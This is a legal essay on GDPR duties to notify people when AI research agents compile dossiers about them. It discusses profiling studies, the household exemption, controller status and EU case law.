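# Duties to notify people when an AI agent compiles information about them

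## The duty to tell people, and what an AI agent changes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal information. It has applied since May 2018, and the United Kingdom keeps its own version. Under the GDPR, a person or body that collects information about someone and decides why and how to use it (the controller) must tell that person (the data subject). The duty holds even when the information comes from elsewhere, so a company that researches someone on the web generally has to tell them, unless one of several exemptions applies.

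AI agents have made it easy to take on this duty without noticing. An agent is a program, built on a large language model, that takes a task in plain words, chooses its own web searches, opens pages and returns finished work. Given little more than a name, it can compile a dossier, a report on one person drawn from many sources, for a few dollars to about a hundred. The person usually has no way of finding out that the dossier exists.

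### Two articles for two situations

Article 13 of the GDPR covers data that the controller gets from the data subject, and Article 14 covers data from any other source, which lawyers call indirect collection. Ursic (2019), in *Uncontrollable*, a doctoral thesis on data subjects' rights, gives an example of each. Someone who opens an account on a social network hands over the data and should get the Article 13 information then. A hiring manager who looks through social media for suitable candidates gets their data without their involvement, and Article 14 requires that they be told, for instance through the job advertisement.

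Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to disclose nearly the same information, and the main differences follow from what each person can already see. A user filling in a form knows what she typed but may not know whether she had to, so Article 13 requires the controller to tell her whether a law or contract obliges her to answer. A person whom somebody has looked up hasn't seen any of the data, so Article 14 adds the categories of data and their source.

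Ursic doubts that the split between Articles 13 and 14 deserves its prominence. The European Commission's original draft covered both situations in a single article, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, restored the two-part structure of the Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor. Ursic would instead base the duty on the context in which the data is collected. That idea has some merit, since few people who tick a box on a sign-up page could say afterwards what they agreed to. But the split matters a good deal for agents, because Article 14 contains exemptions that Article 13 lacks, including one for cases where contacting everybody would take disproportionate effort.

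Nearly everything an agent gathers about a third person falls under Article 14. In *Informing data subjects* (2026), its guidance for developers of AI systems, the CNIL, France's data-protection authority, counts web scraping, file downloads and data from brokers as indirect collection. Relying on a November 2024 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in Case C-169/23, it also counts data that the controller generates itself. On that reading, Article 14 covers a conclusion the agent draws about someone as well as a job title it copies from a website.

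### The Bara judgment

The leading case on why the duty matters is *Smaranda Bara and Others v Președintele Casei Naționale de Asigurări de Sănătate* (2015), which the Court of Justice decided under the old directive. Bara and many of her fellow applicants were self-employed Romanians. According to the Court's press release, *Persons whose personal data are subject to transfer and processing* (2015), the tax authority passed data on their declared income to the National Health Insurance Fund without anyone telling them, and the fund then demanded unpaid contributions.

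A Romanian statute let public bodies send the health funds data for determining who was insured, and an internal protocol specified that this included income, as the EDPS (2015), the supervisory authority for the EU's own institutions, explains in its summary of the case. The Court nevertheless held that EU law precludes two public bodies from transferring and processing people's data in this way without informing them. The fund also had a duty to tell people the purposes of its processing and the categories of data concerned. Wired-Gov's *Personal data transfer & processing between 2 public administrative bodies* reproduces this part of the ruling.

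The Court reasoned that people can ask to see their data, have mistakes corrected or object to its use only if they know that somebody holds it. Kotula (2015), a lawyer who commented on the judgment that year, makes the same point, and Ursic calls the right to information "the precondition for other rights". Her example is Max Schrems, who became famous for suing Facebook over its handling of personal data. He first learned what the company did with data as a student in the United States, from a lecture by one of its privacy lawyers.

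The applicants in *Bara* received a demand for money, which at least gave them something to contest. A person researched by an AI agent may not get even that. A job applicant who never hears back sees only an ordinary rejection, and if the agent's dossier confused him with someone of the same name, he never learns that there was a mistake to correct. I think the Court's reasoning is stronger in that situation than in *Bara* itself.

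### One research run, step by step

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its profiling agent, IcebergExplorer, closely enough that a reader can follow a run from start to finish and work out what a notice would have to report. Commercial research agents differ in detail but follow much the same steps.

To start a run, IcebergExplorer needs a person's full name and main affiliation, such as a university. The user of an ordinary assistant may type much more, including things that no website contains, such as the impression somebody made at a meeting. The prompt is already a small record about a person, and in most products it goes straight to the servers of the agent provider, the company that offers the agent.

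Next the model writes search queries based on the starting details, the facts found so far and a running note on what is missing. Once it knows that the target studied computer science, for example, the note may include a reminder to search GitHub, a site where programmers share code. With each query, the agent sends a search company the target's name and a question about them. The company returns web addresses with snippets of text, so the agent starts collecting personal data before it opens any page. The model scores every snippet for relevance, novelty and promise, and drops those with low scores. Some of the dropped snippets will be about other people with the same name, so the agent has briefly handled data about people who have nothing to do with the task.

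The agent then opens the remaining pages. The model extracts passages about the target from each page, along with the pictures and links, and checks again that it has the right person. The agent queues the links for later rounds. A model that can read images transcribes legible text in the background of the pictures, looks for clues to the location, and identifies the people shown to confirm relationships. The agent collects most of its information at this stage.

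The agent also takes notes. IcebergExplorer stores individual facts, and after each batch of evidence the model adds a fact, replaces an outdated one or deletes one that the evidence refutes. The personal data are now stored, and they are better organized than in any of the sources. Products with long-term memory may carry such notes into later conversations.

Besides taking notes, the model ends each round by writing down conclusions that combine several sources, which it uses in the next round. One volunteer had posted about cafés and restaurants with location tags. No single post was sensitive, but from the pattern the agent inferred a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough estimate of the volunteer's wealth, all of which the volunteer confirmed. An agent can also infer a person's name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka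 and colleagues (2026) gave an agent pseudonymous profiles and had it identify users of the forum Hacker News. When matching accounts across databases, their methods found up to 68% of the true matches, with nine in ten proposed matches correct, while the best method without a language model found almost none.

The software that runs the agent usually keeps logs. A source log, which lists the pages the agent opened, when it opened them and what it took from each, is the most practical way to tell a data subject later where the information came from. It is also another copy of the data, and deleting a fact from the notes does not remove it from the log.

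By the time an AI agent finishes a dossier, the same facts may also be stored in its prompt history, notes and log, on the systems of more than one company. The user may think the dossier is the only record.

### Bystanders

An agent that researches one person also collects data about bystanders, meaning anyone other than the target, typically a relative or a colleague. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had an agent write dossiers on volunteers, and some of the most intimate findings were about other people. One dossier linked a volunteer to her father, a colonel, although neither had written publicly about the connection. Another described how a volunteer's father had vanished from the family home. The volunteers had agreed to the research, but they could not consent for a father or a former partner.

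Commercial tools are designed to look for such people. Clearview, a facial-recognition company, has been testing one that can find a person's possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates, as Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* in September 2026.

Agents also accidentally gather more than they need. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tested what agents take in as well as what they disclose, and found data from outside the task in the working material of all ten agents. The rate ran from about 7% for a small Llama model to 52% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more of their tasks tended to take in more of this data (correlation 0.82), so better agents may well make the problem worse. The measure covers all data from outside the task, and bystanders' details are only part of that.

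### What a dossier costs now

Until recently, the effort of compiling information about ordinary people did much to protect them. American lawyers call this practical obscurity. The facts about a person are public, but so scattered that collecting them is not worth the trouble. Paleka and colleagues tried to measure how much of that protection is left.

The agent described in Antipov (2026), *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, used only sources that anyone can query online, including commercial databases and services that search leaked data. It wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, averaging 12,800 words and about $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read their dossiers through and filled in a questionnaire rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate was that a human would need 30 hours to produce the same thing.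 At professional rates, that is roughly $2,200 of work, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026).

About 80% of the volunteers saw at least one fact that they thought was very hard to find. One dossier listed two relationships with overlapping dates, and the volunteer commented that it "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". Another gave a home address that the volunteer believed was not online. The agent had worked it out from the family's e-mail domain, which abbreviated the street name and house number. The agent also guessed at unlisted subdomains of websites and inferred time zones from the timestamps that programmers leave when they save code.

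The researchers then compared the agent with three professional private investigators, who charged $72 an hour on average. Both had to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and place of residence. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services. They got 55% of the answers right, taking about four hours per case at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, which made it about 18 times cheaper. With an average budget of $70 it got 78%, and it answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could.

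The comparison covered only seven targets, and its rules favored the agent because the investigators could not interview witnesses or visit places. The factor of 18 therefore applies to online research and is little guide to the rest of an investigator's work. The 30 hours are a guess by people who read a dossier about themselves, most of whom have presumably never compiled one. People who volunteer to have an AI investigate them may also differ from people who would refuse. The surprising finds, such as the decoded address, show that an agent can do these things, but not how often it does.

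Nearly 97% of the participants also found at least one mistake in their dossiers. A close check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted. In one dossier, the agent mistook the family cat, which had a Facebook page, for the participant's sister. In another, it wrongly accused a participant of exaggerating their achievements, an error the participant thought could end a career. The participants caught these errors because the researchers showed them the dossiers, which does not happen when an agent is used normally.

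Chen and colleagues used older models and a cheaper set-up. They claim over 90% factual accuracy, in under 10 minutes and for under $3 a person. Those figures come from two samples of 30 people, all of whom had consented. The first was computer scientists drawn at random from the first authors at a recent conference, and two annotators checked every fact by hand. The second was a more varied group of volunteers, who checked their own results.

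| Who did the research | Sample | Facts per person | Accuracy of facts | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 computer scientists | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 30 computer scientists | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 30 computer scientists | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Three doctoral students | 30 computer scientists | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
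| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 30 varied volunteers | 68 | 92% | 6 minutes |

The headline combines results from different rows. The run that cost under $3 used Gemini 2.5 Pro and took 21 minutes, while the runs with over 90% accuracy in under 10 minutes used OpenAI's models. Each figure is accurate enough for its own row, and "a few minutes and a few dollars" is a fair order-of-magnitude summary.

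Academics routinely publish their affiliations and careers, so the first sample shows what an agent can do with people who are easy to find. The second sample has less of this problem, but about half of the study's participants were scholars, and the researchers consider the exposure they measured a likely upper bound. The human "experts" were doctoral students in computer science who spent 18 minutes on each person, which makes them a weak substitute for professionals. Accuracy is the share of reported facts that were true, so it does not measure how much the agent missed.

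In the second group, 75% of participants found that the audit had turned up information published without their consent. Using the agent's list of sources, the researchers helped volunteers file erasure requests with the original publishers and platforms, and got the source material and its copies taken down. Chen and colleagues don't say how many requests were filed, so this evidence is anecdotal. Still, the volunteers learned who held what information about them and then used their rights, which is the sequence the Court had in mind in *Bara*.

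### Three cases

Users of such agents range from individual tenants to firms trying to meet sales targets. Three hypothetical cases, all set in the EU, cover much of that range.

In case A, a woman wants to rent a flat from a private landlord. She has his name and the address from the listing. She uses her own account with a consumer AI assistant to ask whether he owns the flat and whether he has had disputes with earlier tenants. The agent finds an entry in a property register, a local news story about a dispute over a deposit and some angry posts by a former tenant. Its two-page report names the former tenant and the landlord's ex-wife. The woman reads the report and shows it to nobody, and it stays in her chat history.

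In case B, a recruiter at an engineering company has 200 applicants for one vacancy, all of whom have sent a CV with an e-mail address. The recruiter has an agent search the web for each applicant. The company gets the agent from an outside provider under a business contract. The agent writes a page on each person, with strengths, doubts and a guess at how long they would stay in the job. The pages go to two managers, and the company stores them in its recruitment system.

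In case C, a sales firm wants new customers for its office software. It has an agent go through company websites, trade registers and professional networks and build a list of 50,000 people who probably decide on such purchases, most of them in the EU and some in the UK. Each entry holds a name, a job title and an employer. The agent also finds work e-mail addresses for most of the people, but no contact details for several thousand. The firm loads the list into its customer database and plans to send offers over the following year. None of the 50,000 has dealt with the firm before.

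## Is the research covered? Personal data, place and private use

Nobody in the three cases has to notify anyone unless the GDPR applies to the agent's research. The GDPR covers only personal data, applies only to parties with some connection to the EU, and excludes what people do for purely private reasons. It clearly applies to the recruiter in case B and the sales firm in case C. Case A is harder because the GDPR may exempt the woman looking for a flat but still cover the company that runs her assistant.

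### Personal data on public pages

Article 4 of the GDPR, reprinted by the law firm Hannes Snellman in *Chapter I*, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, with no exception for information that is already public. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues joint guidance for the EU's supervisory authorities, takes the same view in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The guidelines list public registers, news outlets, social media, forums and personal websites as typical sources of scraped data. According to the EDPB, the GDPR applies whenever a scraper extracts, cleans, structures or stores personal data from them. The guidelines concern the training of AI models, but a research agent takes much the same steps with the same kinds of page.

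The Court of Justice held in *Satamedia* (2008) that data-protection law applied even to files that contained only material the media had already published. The case concerned two Finnish companies that passed on people's tax data, one in a newspaper and the other by text message. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court treated Google as a controller for its search engine because Google processed data from other people's websites for its own purposes, as van Mil and Quintais (2022) explain in *A Matter of (Joint) control*, an article on voice assistants.

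The GDPR protects natural persons, so a company's turnover or general e-mail address is not personal data in itself. If a dataset contains both kinds of data, the GDPR applies to the personal part. In case C, every entry names a person and gives a job title, so the sales firm cannot treat its list as purely business information. The GDPR does not cover dead people, although member states may protect their data. If the property register in case A still lists the landlord's late father as the owner, the father is not a data subject.

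Article 2(1), which the consultancy DPO Centre reprints in *Material scope*, also requires that the processing be at least partly automated or that the data belong to a filing system. An agent's research always meets this condition because it is automated. The GDPR would not apply if the woman in case A rang a neighbor and remembered the answer.

An agent that loads a page containing personal data processes that data even if it does not keep the page, because Article 4 counts any operation on personal data as processing and lists retrieval and consultation as examples. In *Google Spain*, an Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, suggested that the rules cover even someone who reads a newspaper on a tablet, unless the reading is purely personal. In *Home is where the heart is*, a study of the exemption for private use, van de Sloot (2023) points out that an accountant who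 reads the financial news at home for work would then be processing personal data.

The GDPR therefore covers snippets about people who share the subject's name, even if the agent scores and then drops them. Notifying those people would often be impossible, and under Article 11 a controller need not gather more data just to identify someone. That limits the controller's duties, but the snippets are still personal data.

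A wrong inference is personal data too. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, which would make little sense if false statements were not personal data. Opinions are covered as well. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and the doubts the agent records about each applicant in case B are similar. If the agent in case A attributes a namesake's criminal conviction to the landlord, the statement is false data about the landlord. It may also be true data about the namesake, if anyone could still identify him.

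A name in a log is personal data for as long as the log exists. Logs of agent runs contain many names, because search queries and the addresses of many profile pages include them. Replacing the names with numbers may not make the logs anonymous, since the EDPB's test is whether someone could link the information to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used.

In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court accepted that coded data may be personal for the body that holds the key but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. Malta's data-protection authority (IDPC) reported in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) that the EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation take that ruling into account. But whether identification is realistic depends on the tools available. Lermen and colleagues' agent found most of the true matches between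 pseudonymous accounts, so more and more data without names will meet the definition of personal data.

The European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several EU laws. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and chose to keep the present definition, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and any part of the text may still change until the institutions agree (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

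### A provider outside the EU

Article 3 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) covers processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, such as an office or a subsidiary, wherever the processing takes place. Using an agent that runs on servers in Virginia therefore does not exempt the recruiter in case B. The sales firm in case C must apply the EU rules even to people on its list who live in the UK, and because it intends to sell to them, it must also follow the UK's version of the regulation.

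The GDPR can apply to a provider with no establishment in the EU if it processes data about people in the EU, whatever their citizenship. The processing must relate to offering them goods or services or to monitoring their behavior there. Such a provider may also need to appoint a representative in the EU under Article 27, as ISW Legal's *Territorial scope* notes. Article 3 also extends the GDPR to places where a member state's law applies under international law, such as its embassies.

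Suppose that a company in California, with no office in Europe, runs the assistant in case A and sells subscriptions to people in the EU. It offers the woman a service, so the GDPR plainly covers what it does with her account. Article 3 refers to processing related to offering services to "such data subjects in the Union", and the company could argue that this excludes the landlord because he has bought nothing from it. On a broader reading, Article 3 covers him because he is in the EU and the company looked him up to serve a customer there. The broader reading fits the purpose of Article 3 better, but the wording allows both.

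The rule on monitoring may cover the landlord in any case. Recital 24 links monitoring to tracking people on the internet, including by profiling them to make decisions about them or predict their behavior. Checking a single register entry hardly amounts to that, but working out a person's weekly commute from location tags, as IcebergExplorer did, comes much closer.

For now, providers outside the EU have little guidance on whether the GDPR applies to them. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping do not directly address these companies, but the firm thinks the GDPR likely applies to them.

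The question often won't arise with large providers, because they have European subsidiaries. In *Google Spain*, the American parent company ran the search engine, and the Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising. The Court found that the advertising sales made the search engine profitable and were linked closely enough to it for EU law to apply. An agent provider that sells through a subsidiary in Dublin would have trouble arguing that the subsidiary's sales are separate from the agent.

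### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply when an individual processes personal data in the course of a "purely personal or household activity" (Article 2(2)(c)). Only natural persons can rely on this household exemption, so it does not cover the companies in cases B and C.

Under Recital 18, the exemption covers only activity with no connection to professional or commercial activity. This may include correspondence, keeping addresses, social networking and related online activity. The GDPR still applies to controllers or processors that provide the means for such private processing, so a private user's exemption does not extend to the company that provides the tool.

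The exemption for private use dates from the 1995 directive. By the end of the 1980s, ordinary people were acquiring computers, and the Commission's first example of what it wanted to exempt was a personal electronic diary. According to van de Sloot, the Commission reasoned that private use was unlikely to invade anyone's privacy, and that a law meant to protect private life should not intrude on it. The first reason is weaker when an agent can compile a dossier on a stranger in minutes.

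At the end of 1998, Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in the Swedish parish of Alseda, set up web pages on her home computer for parishioners preparing for confirmation. The pages described her and 18 colleagues, including their work and hobbies, in mildly humorous terms, and in several cases gave a telephone number. She mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working part-time. She was fined 4,000 kronor (about €450) for processing data without notifying the Swedish authority, transferring data abroad and publishing health information. These facts are from the press release on the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003).

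The Court held that describing people on a web page is processing, and that Lindqvist's pages were not purely personal because publishing them on the internet opened the data to an indefinite number of people. The Swedish government and the Advocate General had argued that non-commercial pages of this kind should fall outside EU law, but the Court disagreed.

František Ryneš put up a camera at his home in the Czech Republic after unknown people had attacked it for several years. The camera filmed his own entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, according to Lexgo's *EU Data Protection Rules May Apply to Home Surveillance Cameras* (2015). He published none of the recordings, which went to a hard drive that only he could access, and he put up no notice to tell passers-by about the camera, according to Quimbee's *Ryneš v. Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů*. The camera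 eventually helped to identify the attackers.

The Czech, Italian, Polish and British governments thought the exemption covered Ryneš, while the Austrian, Portuguese and Spanish governments and the Commission thought it did not. In 2014, the Court ruled that it did not, because his camera covered a public space, even if only in part, and so pointed outwards from his private setting. The Court also held that exceptions to data protection must apply only so far as is strictly necessary, so courts should read the exemption narrowly. In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), a case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses made when they went from door to door, the Court combined the public-space test with the one from *Lindqvist*.

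Losing the exemption did not make the camera illegal. The press release on the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-212/13* (2014) says that the directive allowed authorities to weigh Ryneš's interest in protecting his home and family. For this purpose, the Court mentioned several provisions, including the directive's rule on when a controller could skip notifying people whose data it had obtained from another source. A private person who falls under the GDPR therefore has duties, but may also rely on the exemptions from them.

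### Case A and its variations

In case A as it stands, the woman probably owes no notice. She wants to choose a home, has no commercial purpose and has shown the report to nobody. It does not matter whether the landlord lets flats as a business, because the Court held in *Jehovan todistajat* that the exemption depends on the activity of the person who processes the data. Her interest in getting a deposit back one day does not disqualify her either. The Commission wanted to limit the exemption in the GDPR to activity without "gainful interest", but the lawmakers dropped the phrase after critics pointed out that it would exclude people who sell their belongings online.

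According to van Mil and Quintais's summary, the EDPB requires an overall assessment of factors that include the relationship between the two people, the scale and frequency of the processing, and the harm it could do. A two-page report on one landlord is small in scale. The woman has no relationship with the landlord's ex-wife or the former tenant, which counts slightly against her.

If she posts the report online, *Lindqvist* applies and she becomes a controller. In its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted in October, the EDPB still relied on *Lindqvist* to deny the exemption to a photo on a public account. Van de Sloot concludes that the GDPR arguably overrules the Court on this point. During the GDPR negotiations, the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, objected to a rule that would take people outside the exemption merely because anyone could read their blog, and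 proposals to write the "indefinite number" test into the law failed. Given the EDPB's position, relying on this argument would be unsafe. Separate rules for journalism may help some people who publish.

It is less clear whether sharing with a tenants' group counts as private use. The EDPB's example of private sharing is a photo sent only to a family member or friend. Nobody knows exactly when a limited audience becomes an indefinite one. Van de Sloot asks whether an e-mail to 1,000 friends would still count as private use. The Working Party suggested asking, among other things, whether the recipients are a limited circle of friends, family or acquaintances, and whether several people are acting together in an organized way.

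On those criteria, a message to the eight neighbors who share a staircase would probably remain private. Posting to a group with thousands of members and open sign-up is close to publication. A standing file in which members collect reports on landlords resembles the lists in *Jehovan todistajat*, which congregations compiled from individual members' notes. If the group is a registered association and keeps the file itself, it cannot use the exemption.

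In the simplest variation, the woman finds flats for a relocation company, and the research is professional even if she does it in the evening on her private account. Mixed purposes are harder to classify. Suppose she is a freelance designer who would live in the flat and also see clients there. The Working Party had wanted the recital to refer to activity "in pursuit of" a professional aim, but the final text excludes any "connection" with one. On a strict reading, the GDPR would apply when she checks the landlord of her own home. A court might well avoid this result, but the word "purely" would make that difficult.

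### Strangers' pages and a company's servers

So far I have assumed that an agent's research can count as private use. The courts have not ruled on whether it does when the agent runs on a company's servers and reads pages about people the user has never met.

Using a company's servers should not by itself remove the GDPR's exemption for private use. Recital 18 lists social networking among private activities, and social networks run on companies' servers. The rule that the GDPR still applies to those who provide the means for private activities would be pointless if people lost the exemption by using their services. The EDPB also treats personal translation with smart glasses in a private context as exempt, although the glasses may send what they record to an AI company.

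The strangers' pages are a harder case because of *Ryneš*. If the web is a public space, an agent that collects data from it points outwards from the user's private setting, just as the camera did. Van de Sloot reads the Court's judgments as denying the household exemption to data gathered from the public domain. The Advocate General in *Ryneš* would have limited personal activities to those that do not significantly affect other people's personal sphere, and it is hard to claim that some of the dossiers Paleka and colleagues' agent wrote meet that test. Latvian law sets similar limits for private cameras. It denies the exemption to large-scale surveillance of public space and to cases where people use technical aids to structure the information, and structuring information is most of what an agent does.

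On the other side, the Working Party did not rule out that people who harvest open data for personal purposes could rely on the exemption. The Court accepted in *Ryneš* that letters and address books are private even though they incidentally concern other people. Reading a news story also differs from filming passers-by on a footpath, as in that case, because the story was published to be read. If reading strangers' pages were enough to lose the exemption, everyone who looked up a plumber's reviews would be a controller with a duty to notify the plumber, and the reference to online activity in recital 18 would mean very little.

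The exemption also protects the user. *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* (2026), an analysis by the German law firm Noerr, ties it to the right to private and family life in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Working Party once considered lighter duties for private individuals, including some transparency, but preferred to keep the exemption, partly because the duties might burden citizens too much and partly because it was uneasy about authorities examining people's private dealings.

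The better view is that ordinary private research remains exempt when an agent does it, but that intensive research can lose the exemption. *Ryneš* concerned a camera that continuously recorded everyone who passed. A single query about a landlord has little in common with that, but having an agent check a former partner's accounts every morning is similar. The EDPB's criteria of frequency and possible harm fit this distinction better than asking whether the web is a public space. They also make the result harder to predict, and a user cannot always know in advance how much an agent will collect.

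### What the authorities have addressed

The most detailed guidance on agents so far is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, which Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, published in February 2026. It excludes domestic use of agents but notes that such use may also have compliance implications. The UK's ICO published a shorter commentary a month earlier, according to Pliauškaitė in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*. The Dutch authority addressed its February warning about autonomous agents to organizations, according to Covington's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. None of this guidance settles whether a private person may have an agent research someone on the web without telling that person.

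The EDPB's October statement on smart glasses comes closest, because it deals with private people who use AI tools on others. It repeats that the exemption is narrow and depends on the circumstances of each case. It goes further on providers, stating that a company may be a controller in its own right when its AI processes personal data to answer the user, for instance by analyzing a camera image in which other people appear. Such a provider should not rely on its users to inform those people. The statement concerns what a camera captures, not an agent's web searches, but in both cases a company's system processes a stranger's data to answer a private user's question.

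Recital 18 applies the GDPR to both controllers and processors that serve private users, but Van de Sloot points to a gap. If a cloud company merely stores data for an exempt person, there is a processor but no controller, and the duty to notify falls on controllers. In case A, if the provider of the woman's assistant is only a processor, the landlord has no right to a notice from anyone. If the provider is a controller, it must notify him, even though the woman does not have to.

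## Who must give the notice when a user directs the agent

In case A, the woman chose the landlord and the questions, while the provider built and runs the system that chose the pages. Cases B and C also involve a company between the user and the provider. It sets the task and pays for the agent.

A company that uses an agent for its own work must almost always give the notice itself. When a private person uses an agent, who must give the notice depends mainly on what the provider does with the data for its own purposes. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this question.

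### The test for a controller

Article 4(7) of the GDPR defines a controller as the party that, "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of the processing. The fullest official explanation is the EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). The EDPB first asks why the processing takes place and who decided that it should. A processor handles the data on someone else's behalf and has no purpose of its own beyond its business interest in providing the service.

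Every hired company decides some of the details of the processing, so the EDPB distinguishes essential from non-essential means. The essential means are the choices closest to the purpose, such as which data to process, about whom, for how long, and who may see them. Only a controller may make those choices, but a processor may choose the software, the hardware and the detailed security measures. An employer that outsources its payroll remains the controller because it decides whom to pay, how much, and how long to keep the records.

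Agents fit this division badly. The user supplies a name and a question, but the model selects which pages to open, which facts to keep and which bystanders to include. Those choices determine which data are collected and about whom. If they count as the provider's, every provider of a research agent is a controller.

The EDPB's examples can support either side. A company that stores customer data with a large cloud service is still the controller, even if it could not negotiate the standard terms. The cloud service is a processor as long as it stores the data only for its customers and on their instructions. However, the controller must receive a detailed description of the service and actively approve it. On that reasoning, an employer that buys an agent knowing that it searches the open web has chosen the data it collects.

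But the EDPB also treats a law firm as a controller, partly because the firm decides for itself what information to use in a client's case. A private detective would probably be a controller for the same reason, and research agents do much of a detective's work. However, lawyers and detectives exercise judgment about a particular person, whereas nobody at the agent provider considers the applicant or the landlord. That seems a good reason to treat a provider as a processor when it sells an agent to a business and does not use the data for anything else.

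A party that in fact decides why and how to process data is a controller, even if the contract calls it a processor. It can be a controller without seeing the data. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company that commissions market research and specifies the questions is the controller, although it receives only statistics. Not intending to process personal data doesn't exempt a party either. The test applies to each operation separately, so one company can be a processor for the search and a controller for the logs.

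### How far the Court has stretched it

In *Google Spain* (C-131/12, 2014), Mario Costeja González objected that a Google search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to recover debts. Google had not written the notices and did not control the newspaper's website, but the Court still treated it as a controller. Van Mil and Quintais explain that this was partly because Google's processing was additional to the newspaper's and had a further effect on people's rights. The Court noted that a search on a name lets anyone put together a more or less detailed profile of that person.

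The judgment fits a provider that maintains its own index of the web much better than one that runs searches only when a user asks. An agent writes the profile itself, which supports the comparison with Google, but Google had collected and indexed the pages for its own business before anyone typed the name, while an agent usually starts collecting after the user's request.

In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (C-210/16, 2018), a German education company had a fan page on Facebook, which collected data about visitors and gave the company anonymous statistics. A regional data-protection authority ordered the company to take the page down because nobody had told visitors about the collection. The company argued that this was Facebook's responsibility. The Court held that the company was a joint controller because it had chosen to use the page and had set parameters such as its target audience, but that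 joint controllers need not bear equal responsibility. A user who gives an agent a name and a list of questions sets much more precise parameters than the administrator of a fan page.

In *Fashion ID* (C-40/17, 2019), an online clothing retailer had put Facebook's Like button on its website to make its goods more visible, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The Court held that the retailer was a joint controller for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards. The retailer had to inform visitors, but only about the collection and transmission. By the same reasoning, an employer that sends applicants' names to an agent provider is responsible for sending them, and the provider alone is responsible for any later use that it alone decides on.

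An organization can be a controller without ordering a particular collection of data. In *Jehovan todistajat* (C-25/17, 2018), the case about door-to-door notes, the Court also held that the religious community was a controller jointly with its members, because it organized and coordinated the preaching and knew in general terms that members collected data for it. The EDPB notes that the community did not need to have access to the notes or to have given members written instructions about them. An employer that encourages its staff to "use AI" for background checks, and asks no further questions, is in a similar position.

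The newest case is *Russmedia* (C-492/23), which the Court's Grand Chamber decided in December 2025 (CJEU, *Sag C-492/23, Russmedia Digital og Inform Media Press*, 2025, Danish text). The facts below come from the CJEU's press release, *Data protection* (2025). In August 2018, an unidentified person placed an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace stating that a woman offered sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. She said this was untrue. Russmedia, which owned the marketplace, removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but by then it had appeared on other websites. The first court awarded her €7,000, and the appeal court found that Russmedia was merely a host.

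The Court of Justice held that Russmedia was a controller because the advertisement reached the public only through its marketplace. According to EU Law Analysis' *Image rights and false claims* (2025), the Court applied the test from its earlier cases, which depends on whether a party influences the processing for its own purposes. Lewis Silkin's *When an ad reveals too much* (2025) explains that Russmedia met this test because it published the data for commercial or advertising purposes that went beyond serving the advertiser, and because it set the parameters for distributing the advertisements. Russmedia and the advertiser were joint controllers, even though the advertiser was anonymous.

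An agent provider also makes money from what its users ask for and sets the parameters. But Russmedia published the woman's data on the open internet, while a consumer assistant shows its report to the person who asked. The judgment therefore applies most directly to providers that let users publish dossiers on the provider's own site. It may reach further if a provider claims rights over what users type and receive, such as the right to reuse chats. Russmedia's terms gave it extensive rights to use its customers' content, but Reed Smith's *The ECJ's Russmedia judgment* notes that it is unclear how much this clause influenced the outcome.

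### The room-mate and the voice assistant

In 2022, before *Russmedia*, van Mil and Quintais concluded that the Court's approach would turn ordinary people into controllers. In the first of their three Google Assistant scenarios, Alice asks the assistant to look something up. She is the data subject and Google is the controller. In the second, she asks for a song on Spotify. Google and Spotify are joint controllers for collecting her request and passing it on, and each is the sole controller for what it does next.

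In the third scenario, Alice's room-mate Bob asks for a different song. Alice is now a joint controller of Bob's data because she chose the device, left it on standby, and had her own purpose, entertaining her guest. The household exemption would probably protect her at home, but probably not if she carried the assistant around on her phone and it picked up the voices of passers-by.

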